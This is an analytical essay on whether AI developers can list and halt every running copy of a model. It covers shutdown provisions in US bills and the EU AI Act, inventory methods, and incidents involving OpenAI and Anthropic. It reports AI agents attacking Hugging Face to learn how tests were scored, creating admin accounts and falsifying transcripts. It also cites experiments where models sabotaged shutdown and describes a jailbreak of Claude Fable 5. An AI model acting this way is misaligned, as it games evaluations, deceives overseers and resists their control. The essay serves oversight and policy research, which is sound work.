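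The announcement's other example fits no better. In June the government used export law against two Anthropic models after someone demonstrated a way around their safeguards. A person getting around a safeguard is different from a system altering its own restrictions, and Perez notes that the government disclosed no specific national-security finding. The Secretary probably could not have identified a covered incident.

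### What happens after an order

A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the technical records of how it had been running), notify operators and users where practicable, and confirm to the Secretary that it had carried out the order. The draft requires these steps "as soon as practicable" but, like SB 1047 with its "promptly", sets no fixed deadline for an emergency stop.

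Preserving the weights makes sense because investigators may need to run the model again to learn why it misbehaved. It also makes the shutdown reversible, and the draft does not specify when the company may restart the system.

The Secretary would then have to verify compliance through an audit, telemetry, on-site inspection or some other forensic review, whereas SB 1047 had no specific check after a shutdown. But the draft does not require a company to keep a list of its running copies, so inspectors might begin by trying to reconstruct one.

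The audit also comes late, and the draft doesn't require a company to demonstrate its shutdown capability before an emergency, for example in a yearly drill, although the Secretary might add this by rule. Incident reports would be slow too. A company would have 15 days to report that its model had, say, interfered with a shutdown instruction, and the Secretary cannot order a response to an incident that nobody has noticed.

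Ordinary violations could cost up to $2 million a day, and violations of the emergency provisions up to $20 million a day. A company that only just met the revenue test could, after defying an order for 25 days, owe as much as it had earned from the system in the previous year. Unlike SB 1047, the bill does not make fines depend on harm. It forgives minor violations and technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them, so a developer that found a group of copies it couldn't halt might escape a fine by fixing the problem within that time.

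A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider an order within 48 hours, but would have to obey it in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

### The attempt in the Senate

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to get a simpler bill through the Senate on September 16. His AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States. According to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Kennedy said the companies, not the government, would be responsible for using it. The Lieu bill, by contrast, would let the government order a shutdown.

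Kennedy asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it. Paul argued that an open-ended requirement could affect search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into "drug prescription analysis". He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI, which Kennedy rejected as another delay. The Senate never voted on the bill, so the episode shows little about how many senators would support it.

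Paul's worry about breadth is reasonable for a rule that applies to every advanced model. The thresholds in the House bill only partly address it. A hospital's prescription tool would be exempt unless its supplier earned $500 million a year from it. A large search engine might well be covered, because the draft includes companies that operate a system containing an expensive model. That seems acceptable if the company only has to switch off the AI component, but the draft doesn't say whether the rest of the search engine may stay on.

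The political prospects were poor even before Paul objected. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that neither Kennedy's bill nor two others, from Senators Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley, had a timetable for a vote. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged that Congress had essentially lost its chance to act before the November elections. Senate negotiators were also working on a broader draft, which Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, said would combine a duty of care for AI companies with a power to block unsafe models.

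A month later, Frazier and Lisa Klaassen (2026) wrote in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it was still "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The House draft does name who may give the order, but the criticism is fair about what the switch shuts off.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The July 22, 2026 draft of the FRONTIER Act, which lists Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, as its sponsor, is mostly about disclosure and outside assessment. But section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model. An order could therefore cover copies that a company kept running internally after withdrawing the model from the public.

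The draft does not require developers to maintain the ability to stop a model. A developer could make no preparations until an order arrived, and then face a penalty of up to $10 million for each day it failed to comply. Anyone who wilfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years. These penalties give developers a strong reason to prepare, but a developer that had not prepared might be unable to obey an order.

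The Secretary could act only on an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the draft ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. The model must contribute in one of several ways, such as helping to make a weapon or evading human control. The Secretary could act before any harm occurred, whereas the Kill Switch draft requires an incident first. But if a model quietly copied itself to an outside server, the Secretary could not act without connecting it to harm on that scale.

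Section 8 is more precise than the Kill Switch draft about who must obey an order. An order binds the developer, its affiliates and their successors, along with anyone else who knows of the order and acts "in concert or participation" with them in the suspended activity. A cloud partner that kept selling access after receiving notice would probably itself be violating the order. A stranger running downloaded weights would not be, because that person isn't acting with the developer.

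Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order under the draft extends to versions of the model that someone has fine-tuned, compressed or merged with another model. It also extends to new models trained in substantial part on the original's outputs after the developer receives the order. This avoids SB 1047's lack of clarity about cheap fine-tunes. However, the wide definition of the model doesn't widen the group of people bound, so an order could cover a stranger's fine-tuned copy without binding the stranger.

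Each order must include a timeline for compliance and the criteria for lifting it. The Secretary could therefore demand a stop within an hour in one case and a week in another, which suits emergencies better than a single statutory deadline. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after a new finding of imminent risk. But section 8 requires no audit like the Kill Switch bill's, so it is less clear how the government would find out if a few hundred copies were still running.

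The two House bills would also conflict if Congress passed both as drafted. Under the FRONTIER Act, any federal official, including the President, may restrict a developer's use of a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk only under section 8. Another law can authorise such a restriction only if it "expressly refers" to section 8, and the Kill Switch draft does not. So a developer that received a shutdown order from Homeland Security could argue in court that the order was unenforceable.

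The FRONTIER Act would override new state requirements on risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. That appears to cover a rule like the one California considered for SB 53, which would have required developers to disclose whether they could shut down their copies. It does not clearly cover a requirement that developers be able to shut them down, like the one in SB 1047, so states might still be able to impose one.

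### European rules on stopping

The EU AI Act divides the power to stop among three parties. Article 14 requires suppliers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to build them so that a human overseer can interrupt them. Perez quotes the requirement as "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts the system in a safe state. The overseer normally works for the organisation using the system. Pressing the button in one hospital would stop that hospital's system, but the underlying model would keep running for everyone else.

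If the hospital reaches the model through a cloud service, the button might end only the hospital's sessions and leave every copy running. That is probably enough for the hospital's patients, but it doesn't show that anyone could stop the whole model.

Under Article 26, organisations that use a high-risk system must suspend their use of it and inform the supplier and the authorities if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. This rule can apply to copies on a customer's premises, which the developer may be unable to stop. But it relies on each customer acting separately, and one that sees no problem with its own copy may keep it running.

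Article 93 comes closest to a power to stop a whole model. The European Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Act defines the recall of an AI system as a measure "aiming to achieve" its return, its removal from service or the disabling of its use. A provider can aim for these results without achieving them, particularly once strangers have downloaded the weights. A provider that ignores a request can face a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Like the FRONTIER Act, Article 93 lets an official demand a stop but doesn't require the provider to prove beforehand that it could carry one out.

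### How common such rules are

Perez looked for stopping rules in forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found binding ones in only seven. South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, for example, provides for an "emergency shutdown" of certain services. None of the forty fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when operation could resume. The two House bills address some of these gaps, one by requiring companies to preserve weights and the other by requiring criteria for lifting an order.

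Perez argues that the image of a switch misleads lawmakers. Many parties share control over an AI agent, including the developer, the cloud company and the customer, so if one of them stops it, the activity may continue elsewhere. He would therefore require a stopping capacity at each site where someone can halt an agentic system, and give the authorities emergency power over the computing infrastructure it runs on. This duty would cover some copies that the developer cannot reach. It would also spread responsibility across many parties, whereas the shutdown test makes one developer responsible for all the copies the test covers.

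### Termination in campaign texts

Campaigners have proposed stronger principles than these laws contain. Under the Universal Guidelines for AI, an institution that has established an AI system must terminate it if human control is no longer possible. But an institution that has lost control of a system may also have lost the means to terminate it. The principle works only if the institution secured those means before losing control, which the guideline does not expressly require.

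The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a 2025 appeal for international limits on AI, suggests prohibiting the development of any system that people could not immediately terminate after losing meaningful control of it. It separately suggests banning systems that can replicate themselves without explicit human authorisation. A system that replicated without authorisation would break the replication ban even if its developer could halt every copy within a minute. Authorised copying would comply with that ban even if nobody could halt the copies, though the first prohibition might then apply.

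The IDAIS statement also allows replication only with human approval. None of these texts makes the permissibility of copying depend on whether the copies can be shut down.

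## Can a developer list every copy it is running?

The shutdown test requires a developer to list its running copies, because K, as defined earlier, must include every copy the test covers. SB 1047 did not require such a list, and neither House bill would.

A company that runs its own models already knows about most of the running copies because its own software starts them. The last few can be hard to find. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered another version of a research model six days after it had reportedly shut down the whole family.

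### What the list would hold

The test covers only running copies, but a developer would also want to list the stored copies that could be started, and the agent sessions, which show what the running copies are working on.

| Entry | Details to record | Main source | What the source tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored copy | Model version, device, location, owner | Storage access logs | Backups, caches, research checkpoints |
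| Running copy | Model version, machine, chips, start time, person who can order a halt | Deployment records and hardware schedulers | Copies started by hand or by other software |
| Agent session | Task, running copies used, accounts used, person who launched it | Agent identifiers | Subagents, and sessions that share an account |

The location should include the machine and the company that houses it, because a rented machine may be in someone else's building. The responsible person should have the authority to order a halt at any hour. The researcher who trained the model may not have that authority.

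Public documents contain little about who has that authority. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, reconstructed a generic AI company's safety controls from published frameworks, regulations and other public material. For four of the controls, including the authority to pause or restrict AI systems, they found no named person or body in charge. They found someone with the power to expand a deployment temporarily before an audit, but nobody with a matching power to cut one back. They acknowledge that companies may have assigned these jobs without saying so publicly.

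### Building the list

A developer could begin with its storage access logs, which record when an account or program reads or writes a file. Each read of the weights may create another copy. The developer can trace the data to the device that received it, add that device to the list, and search its logs too.

This search misses copies made below the level of individual files. A backup system may duplicate an entire disk without any separate record that it read the weights. A machine may also cache the weights on its own disk so that the model starts faster next time. The central log then shows only the first read, and not any later copying of the weights from that machine.

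Checkpoints, the snapshots saved during training, add many more stored copies. A two-month training run that saved a checkpoint every hour would leave more than 1,400, unless someone deleted the older ones. Most are of little interest, but each is a working model that someone could run.

The developer can also scan its disks for copies. The security guidance *Deploying AI Systems Securely* recommends recording a hash of each model release. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents, so two identical files have the same hash even if their names differ. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so the scan would miss fine-tuned variants and any copy that someone had compressed or encrypted.

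Some companies keep a registry of their models, which helps if people use it. *Model inventory management*, a guide from Amazon Web Services, describes two arrangements. Each business unit can register models in its own account, or a central account can hold all the models that the company's automated systems produce. With separate accounts, the developer has to merge several registries to get a full list. A central account is simpler, but it may not include a checkpoint that a researcher saved by hand.

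Deployment records are more useful for listing running copies. The software that starts and stops copies in ordinary service produces these records, which show which version of a model is running on which machines. They must be updated in real time. If a fleet started about 260 new copies a day, the rate at which the fleet in *Cap-and-Track* lost them, a list updated hourly would be missing about eleven by the end of each hour.

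Even live deployment records cover only the copies that the deployment software started. Fierce Network's *Model weights are the heart of AI’s intelligence*, reporting on work by the research organisation RAND, lists five settings where a company may need to protect weights: training, research, internal deployment, public service and customers' premises. A researcher may load a checkpoint by hand to test it. Some training jobs also start their own copies, because the model has to attempt tasks before the training software can reward it for succeeding. Both kinds of copy may not appear in the public service's records.

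The hardware scheduler, the program that assigns computing jobs to chips, can help find these copies. A researcher on a shared cluster normally has to go through it. Its records show which account has which chips, but often not what the job is doing. A job called "test-7" might be running a leading model or processing a spreadsheet. The records also don't cover machines outside the cluster, such as a few GPUs that a team rented separately.

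Agent identifiers supply the last part of the list. The system that launches a session can give it a unique identifier and attach that identifier to every model call and command. The logs would then show what each session did and which running copy it used. *Law at the Speed of AI*, the legal framework that would register each new agent at its creation, depends on something like this. But an agent may start a subagent without giving the subagent its own identifier. And if a thousand sessions share an account, another company's server may not be able to distinguish them.

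### Why the list can't prove that it is complete

A developer can't discover an unlisted copy of its weights by recounting the listed ones, because copying a file leaves the original where it was. If the developer has 40 listed copies and someone makes another, it will still count 40. A stolen crate, by contrast, would show up in a warehouse count because it would be missing.

The developer therefore has to look for the act of copying, which it can detect only on systems that keep logs. A log with no suspicious entries might mean that nobody copied the weights, or that somebody copied them from an unlogged backup. More logging makes the second explanation less likely but can't rule it out.

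Running copies are easier to account for than stored ones because they occupy chips. Suppose a developer controls 60,000 chips and each running copy needs eight. Its 6,000 listed copies use 48,000 chips, training uses 11,000, and 600 are idle. The remaining 400 chips could be running 50 unlisted copies, and the developer would know which machines to search.

This check can miss copies too. Some of the 11,000 training chips may be running copies that the training software started, so the developer would also have to look inside the training jobs. The check works only on hardware that the developer can count, so it is much more useful for the custody version of the shutdown test than for the universal version.

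Inspectors could also pick copies at random from the machines themselves and look each one up on the list. This would find large gaps quickly, but finding small ones would take many checks. If ten of the 6,000 copies are missing from the list and the inspectors check 100, they have about an 85 percent chance of finding nothing wrong. They would have to check about 1,550 to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the ten. The shutdown test allows no missing copies, so passing this inspection would be good evidence but not proof.

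### Keeping fewer stored copies

A shorter list is easier to keep accurate, and security guidance generally favours keeping weights in few places. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends encrypting weights, restricting access to authorised staff, and storing them on secure servers instead of local devices. RAND (2024) points out that most people who use a model don't need to read the full weights. A company can give them an interface that runs the model without letting them copy it.

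RAND also expects the size of leading models to make unauthorised copying easier to notice. This is more convincing for copies that leave the data centre than for copies made inside it. Sending one terabyte takes more than two hours over a connection of one gigabit per second, but only 80 seconds over a hundred-gigabit link inside a data centre, where such transfers are routine. If a fleet loads the weights 260 times a day, one extra load adds less than half a percent to the total.

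Mistakes create copies as well. The law firm Hogan Lovells's summary of ways someone might steal weights includes badly configured systems that leave additional copies without proper monitoring. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* recommends creating another copy as good practice, an encrypted archive of every release, with the keys in a secure vault. This is sensible because a company that lost its only copy would have to train the model again, but the developer has to include the archive in its list.

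A stricter option is to confine the weights to highly secure data centers. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes facilities with limited connections and fixed software, designed to protect models against the most capable governments. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that the restrictions make them unsuitable for many other uses. A popular chatbot would probably still need thousands of copies elsewhere.

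The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a secure internal registry of all devices and locations that store an unreleased model's weights, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The code is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes, but it is meant to help companies comply with the AI Act. The European Commission says that the code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

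This registry nearly provides the part of the list that covers stored copies, but it probably does not cover running copies. The code has separate rules for weights in temporary storage, which suggests that a developer need not register a machine each time it loads a model. A company with ten storage sites could register all of them correctly and still not know how many copies it had started from them.

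### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant them to work separately, but about 1,200 began exchanging messages. About 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the tests. The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research.

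Those 1,200 agents were sessions, and OpenAI's technical report on the incident doesn't give the number of running copies that served them. About 95 percent of the agents used an internal research model. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access to its servers on July 13. This stopped the intrusion but did not halt any copy, because the models were running on OpenAI's machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes a log of more than 17,000 events. At that point the company did not know which model was behind them, and thought the attacker might have used an open-weight model or a commercial one with its safeguards bypassed.

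OpenAI didn't know either when it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on July 17 to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's own network. While investigating, staff found some Hugging Face credentials that the agents had collected. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it already had. Hugging Face had also found the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

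OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents on July 20, a week after Hugging Face had stopped the activity. Perez writes that OpenAI did this "four days later", which therefore means four days after Hugging Face's public disclosure.

A complete list of running copies would probably not have helped OpenAI discover the attack sooner. OpenAI had launched the tests itself, and its report doesn't mention any agent copying model weights. On July 12, the list would presumably have shown only the models, tests and machines that OpenAI expected. OpenAI could recognise the attack only by knowing what the sessions were doing.

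Even that might not have been enough without good judgment. On June 27, staff traced an earlier alert to a run of the same test and found that its agents were using an internal service to pass messages. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. They knew which run was responsible and had some idea of what it was doing, but didn't think it was serious.

#### A model missing from the list

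The quality of OpenAI's list mattered more once the company began shutting models down. According to OpenAI, by July 23 there were reports that every workload using the research model's family had stopped. On July 25 the company stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives. In a July 28 update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated the model. On July 29 it shut down another checkpoint from the same family, which it described as "low-traffic".

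OpenAI doesn't explain why it took until then to identify the checkpoint. Low traffic may have been part of the reason, since a copy that answers few requests attracts little attention. Or staff may have known about the job without realising that it belonged to this family. Either way, a running copy under OpenAI's control was apparently missing from its list of copies in this family, and on July 23 the company would have failed the custody version of the shutdown test.

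This is the best available evidence on how hard it is to make a complete list, and it is discouraging, given that OpenAI knew which family of models it was looking for, had teams from across the company working on the problem, and had brought in outside experts. But research checkpoints are probably the hardest case. A developer might do much better with copies in public service, because they all come from the same deployment software.

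#### Identifying the agents

OpenAI also had to search for the sessions involved. It first gave METR about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. Later it searched for any agent that had used the main message board and found 1,196. To check this larger set, METR picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. It concluded that the set covered the agents behind well over 95 percent of the board's activity. That is good coverage for an investigation, but a list of running copies with the same accuracy could leave out hundreds in a fleet of 10,000.

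Better identifiers would have made this easier. Many research jobs had used the same credential for the internal service where the agents exchanged messages, so no one could tell from the credential alone which agent was responsible. The agents also chose their own names. One called itself PHASEONE10841 after its task, and a second agent with the same task picked a name that also began with PHASEONE. METR at first thought PHASEONE referred to a phase of some larger project.

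The agents had also created 22 administrator accounts, which OpenAI's responders removed on July 20. An identifier is of limited use if an agent can invent another, so the system that launches a session has to issue the identifier, and the agent must not be able to change it or create new ones.

The records of what each agent did were also imperfect. Most of METR's transcripts were missing some activity, and in at least 96 an agent had made the transcript show a different command from the one that actually ran. METR found only small, obvious tests of this trick but couldn't rule out subtler cases. It also never learned why a large share of the agents had stopped at the same moment around the start of July 12. A proper list of sessions would include when and why each one ended.

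OpenAI is now building company-wide tools to find test workloads by type, agent or task, and to halt them. It has also expanded its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions. It estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI aims to monitor every workload that connects a model to tools, but it will need a complete list of those workloads to know whether it has succeeded.

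## How quickly and completely can a developer halt its copies?

Once a developer has found its copies, it still has to stop them, which can mean anything from closing customers' accounts to destroying the files that hold the weights. The table lists six steps a developer can take on machines it owns or rents.

| Step | What it ends | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke users' access | Requests from outside | Running copies, and any use inside the company |
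| End agent sessions | Tasks in progress | Running copies, and actions already sent to other systems |
| Stop running copies | Output from those copies | Software that may start replacements |
| Block automatic restarts | Automatic replacements | Copies that people start by hand |
| Cut hardware or power | All computing on those machines | Copies elsewhere, and files on disk |
| Seal or delete stored weights | New copies made from those files | Copies already running, and files nobody listed |

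### From closing accounts to deleting files

A developer revokes access at the point where the service checks who is making a request. The developer can turn every customer away there without changing anything on the machines that run the copies, so the copies stay loaded for use inside the company.

To end an agent session, the developer has to stop the program that carries out the model's actions. A language model only produces output, so if that output calls for sending an email, a separate program has to send it. Perez points out that this program is conventional software. The developer can stop it by revoking its passwords or cutting its connection, whatever the model writes.

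A developer that controls the program can halt it without the model's cooperation. Telling the model to stop is less reliable. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of runs, even when explicitly told to allow shutdown. Most models resisted more when they were told this in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. These were artificial tests, and nobody knows how often models would do this in ordinary use.

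Ending a session doesn't undo what the agent has already done. It may have emailed a supplier, scheduled a payment for Friday or changed records in a customer's database. The payment will still go out unless someone finds it in the logs and cancels it. Stopping only the model can be worse, because the program may go on carrying out instructions it has already received.

To stop a running copy, a developer must end its process and clear the weights from the chips' memory. But serving software automatically replaces missing copies. At the loading speeds described earlier, a developer that halted its copies but left the software's target number of copies at 6,000 could have replacements answering requests within three minutes. It should set the target to zero before halting anything, and also stop any training jobs that start their own copies. Someone could still start a copy by hand, so the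 developer would also need to withdraw permission to read the weights.

Cutting a building's power stops every copy running there, including unlisted ones, but it also stops everything else in the building. Perez warns that the power cut may destroy or corrupt the logs that investigators would need. When the power returns, the machines may load the model again unless the developer has blocked restarts.

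Perez also describes proposals for chips that would stop working unless someone periodically renewed their authorisation. The developer would not have to reach every chip with a command, because a chip it had lost contact with would eventually stop by itself. A copy could keep running until its chip's authorisation expired, so if each authorisation lasted a day, the copy could run for almost a day after the decision to stop it.

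Halting the copies leaves the stored weights in place. A developer can seal them by encrypting the files and withholding the keys, which is reversible and keeps the model available to investigators. OpenAI lists checkpoint encryption among the protections it added for GPT-6 Astra, a model with advanced hacking abilities. Sealing a file has no effect on copies that have already loaded it.

Complete deletion is permanent, but it is hard to prove to outsiders that a deletion was complete. Perez gives the example of Everalbum, a photo company that had trained face-recognition software on its users' pictures without proper consent. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission gave the company ninety days to delete the resulting models, and the proof was the company's own sworn statement. The shutdown test doesn't require deletion, but a developer that keeps the weights can always start the copies again.

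### The slowest site sets the time

Suppose a developer runs its copies at *n* sites, and site *i* takes a time *t*ᵢ to stop after receiving the order. The time to full shutdown is

T = max(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ).

Full shutdown takes as long as the slowest site, so the average time per site is irrelevant. If 19 sites each stop in two minutes and the twentieth takes six hours because the only person with access is asleep, the average is about 20 minutes, but full shutdown takes six hours.

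A full shutdown also becomes less reliable as sites are added. If each of 20 sites has an independent 99 percent chance of stopping before the deadline, the chance that all of them do is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 percent. To have a 99 percent chance of stopping all 20 in time, the developer would need each site to be about 99.95 percent reliable.

Real sites are unlikely to be independent, because they often share the software that delivers the shutdown order. If a single fault could block the order everywhere, the chance of stopping all 20 sites might be as high as 99 percent, but in the other 1 percent of cases none would stop. A backup at each site helps if it doesn't share the fault. If someone at each site could cut the power, and succeeded nine times out of ten when the ordinary method failed, each site's reliability would rise to 99.9 percent and the chance of a complete stop to 98 percent.

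The same problem appears when one counts copies instead of sites. Halting 99.9 percent of 6,000 copies leaves six running, so the developer fails the test. Those six might be idle, or one might be serving the sessions that prompted the shutdown. If each copy independently had a 99.9 percent chance of stopping, the developer's first attempt would have only about a 1 in 400 chance of halting all 6,000.

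A second shutdown order would probably stop a copy that missed the first because of a network fault, but it would not stop a copy missing from the developer's list, since the order would go to the same addresses.

All these figures are measured from the moment someone gives the order, and noticing a problem can take longer than halting the copies. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's new procedure for internal work, which aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are supposed to pause the activity.

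An hour could therefore pass before anyone stops anything. At the median of 2.74 seconds per model call mentioned earlier, an agent doing nothing else could make about 1,300 calls in that hour. Still, this is a clear improvement on June 27, when OpenAI's on-call staff let the suspicious test run continue.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, Anthropic had to cut off access to its best models for nearly all users in a single evening. It had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on June 9. Both were the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to trusted organisations working on cyber defence. Amazon researchers then got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and Amazon alerted the government.

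Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports, citing a source at Anthropic, that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic did not do so. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

The 90 minutes was the time demanded, not the time the withdrawal took. Users lost access about nine hours after the telephone call and a little over four and a half hours after the written order. Even the shorter figure doesn't measure how fast Anthropic could act, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent part of the evening talking to the government.

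Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the order required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting the models or transferring them to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. The order did not require Anthropic to shut anything down. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says everyone else lost access too because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

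The government seems to have expected this. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Amodei called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick after realising that the order effectively meant taking the models offline. Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

Access returned in stages. A June 26 letter, described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), let Anthropic supply Mythos to approved organisations without a licence. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable came back on Anthropic's own services the next day, with cloud companies' platforms to follow. Before the government lifted the controls, its testers had rejected Anthropic's first fixes as inadequate. The company eventually trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked Amazon's technique more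 than 99 percent of the time.

The episode is good evidence that a developer can quickly end public access to a widely used model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the model as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The episode is much weaker evidence that a developer can halt all running copies, because Anthropic has not published how many it stopped, if any, or how long that took. The order barred foreign staff from using the models but allowed American staff to continue using them.

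Some copies probably kept running inside the company, or started again soon afterwards. During the suspension, Anthropic compared Fable's abilities with those of other models and developed new safeguards for it, and government researchers tested those safeguards. They could hardly have done this without running the model. Stored copies certainly survived, since Fable was back within three weeks.

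### OpenAI's pause of work on Astra

OpenAI's pause in August 2026 was the reverse case, since it affected work inside the company on Astra, a model still in development and not yet available to the public. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking abilities in Astra. Under the company's safety framework, that could mean finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

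OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company was pausing internal activities involving Astra "that do not yet meet" stricter security controls. The controls included isolated test environments, limited network access and stronger protection for the weights. Work that already met them could continue.

OpenAI was still recovering from the Hugging Face incident at the time. Immediately after the incident, it had stopped running its leading models in research clusters for jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then reviewed each job to decide whether it could resume. For two weeks, OpenAI also suspended reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on the latest models it intended to release.

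On August 18 many Astra jobs were still waiting for more secure environments, and OpenAI was moving safety research to the front of the queue. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted a large training run on August 28 but was still holding back some smaller experiments on September 1.

OpenAI's partial halt is better evidence about internal copies than the Anthropic withdrawal, because OpenAI evidently could sort its research jobs and keep some of them stopped for weeks. But it never tried to halt every copy of Astra, and it has not published how many copies it stopped or how long after the decision the last one stopped. A company that chooses when to halt a job can first let it finish or save its progress, which an emergency might not allow.

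OpenAI has since added automatic stops for individual tasks. When its monitors detect possible unauthorised behaviour by Astra, they may pause a task in ChatGPT or Codex (OpenAI's coding tool) until the user reviews it. If the task reaches the model through OpenAI's API, they stop it. OpenAI accepts that the monitors will sometimes interrupt legitimate work. These stops end agent sessions, but the copies of the model that serve those sessions keep running.

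### Perez's study of 1,213 incidents

Perez looked for a broader pattern in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms. He removed cases in which AI was incidental, which left 1,213 incidents. In 972 of them, or about 80 percent, nothing stopped the system while it was causing harm.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company or other private institution | 76 |
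| A government agency or executive order | 58 |
| A court | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical cutoff inside the system | 32 |
| Nothing | 972 |

Perez then asked what could have stopped the 972 that continued. In 340 cases, somebody had a way to stop the system and didn't use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 cases and the technology was missing in 126.

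Agentic systems, which pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision, showed the opposite pattern. Of the 632 cases, 35 involved such systems, and in 30 of those the technology was missing. Fifteen involved vehicles, eight involved robots and only six involved software agents, so the result is weak evidence that developers lack the means to halt AI agents.

In the study, "missing technology" could mean that a robot was unable to detect a hazard in time. Perez classed the gap as technical for this reason in the case of a shopping mall's security robot that knocked into a small child and resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, so switching them off was evidently not the problem.

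Perez also describes limits in the coding. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, read the reports and classified each incident separately. They agreed about 80 percent of the time on what had stopped the system, but only about 60 percent on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez resolved the disagreements under rules he had fixed beforehand, and decided the disputed agentic cases himself. He has no agreement figure for the choice between missing technology and missing authority, and he did not plan the comparison by autonomy in advance. When he rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed, he changed five.

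The catalogue also omits unreported harms, and it is especially unlikely to include a shutdown that quietly prevented harm. The study is reasonable evidence that people seldom interrupt harmful AI systems in time, but it provides very little evidence about whether a developer could halt 6,000 copies of a language model.

### Drills and outside checks

A developer won't know how reliably it can shut down its copies until it tries. *The Once and Future Fable 2*, an essay on the June withdrawal, urges people to work out how to "take down a given model" before they have to, because a government or company that improvises may do it destructively.

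Few developers have promised to prepare for a full shutdown. Perez examined policies from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft and found that none requires the company to build the ability to stop a running model. Microsoft comes closest by asking developers to describe how they would turn features off and how long the change would take to reach every endpoint.

Ordinary operation provides some practice at halting copies, because individual copies stop all the time, as they did in the fleet that lost about 260 a day to other uses of its hardware. But the serving software was supposed to replace those copies, and a shutdown drill has to check that no replacements start.

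A developer could avoid most of the disruption by testing one site at a time while the others took over its work. With 20 equal sites, the other 19 would each handle about 5 percent more. These drills would not cover a fault that affected every site at once, so the developer would also need an occasional full shutdown, perhaps of an older model with few users.

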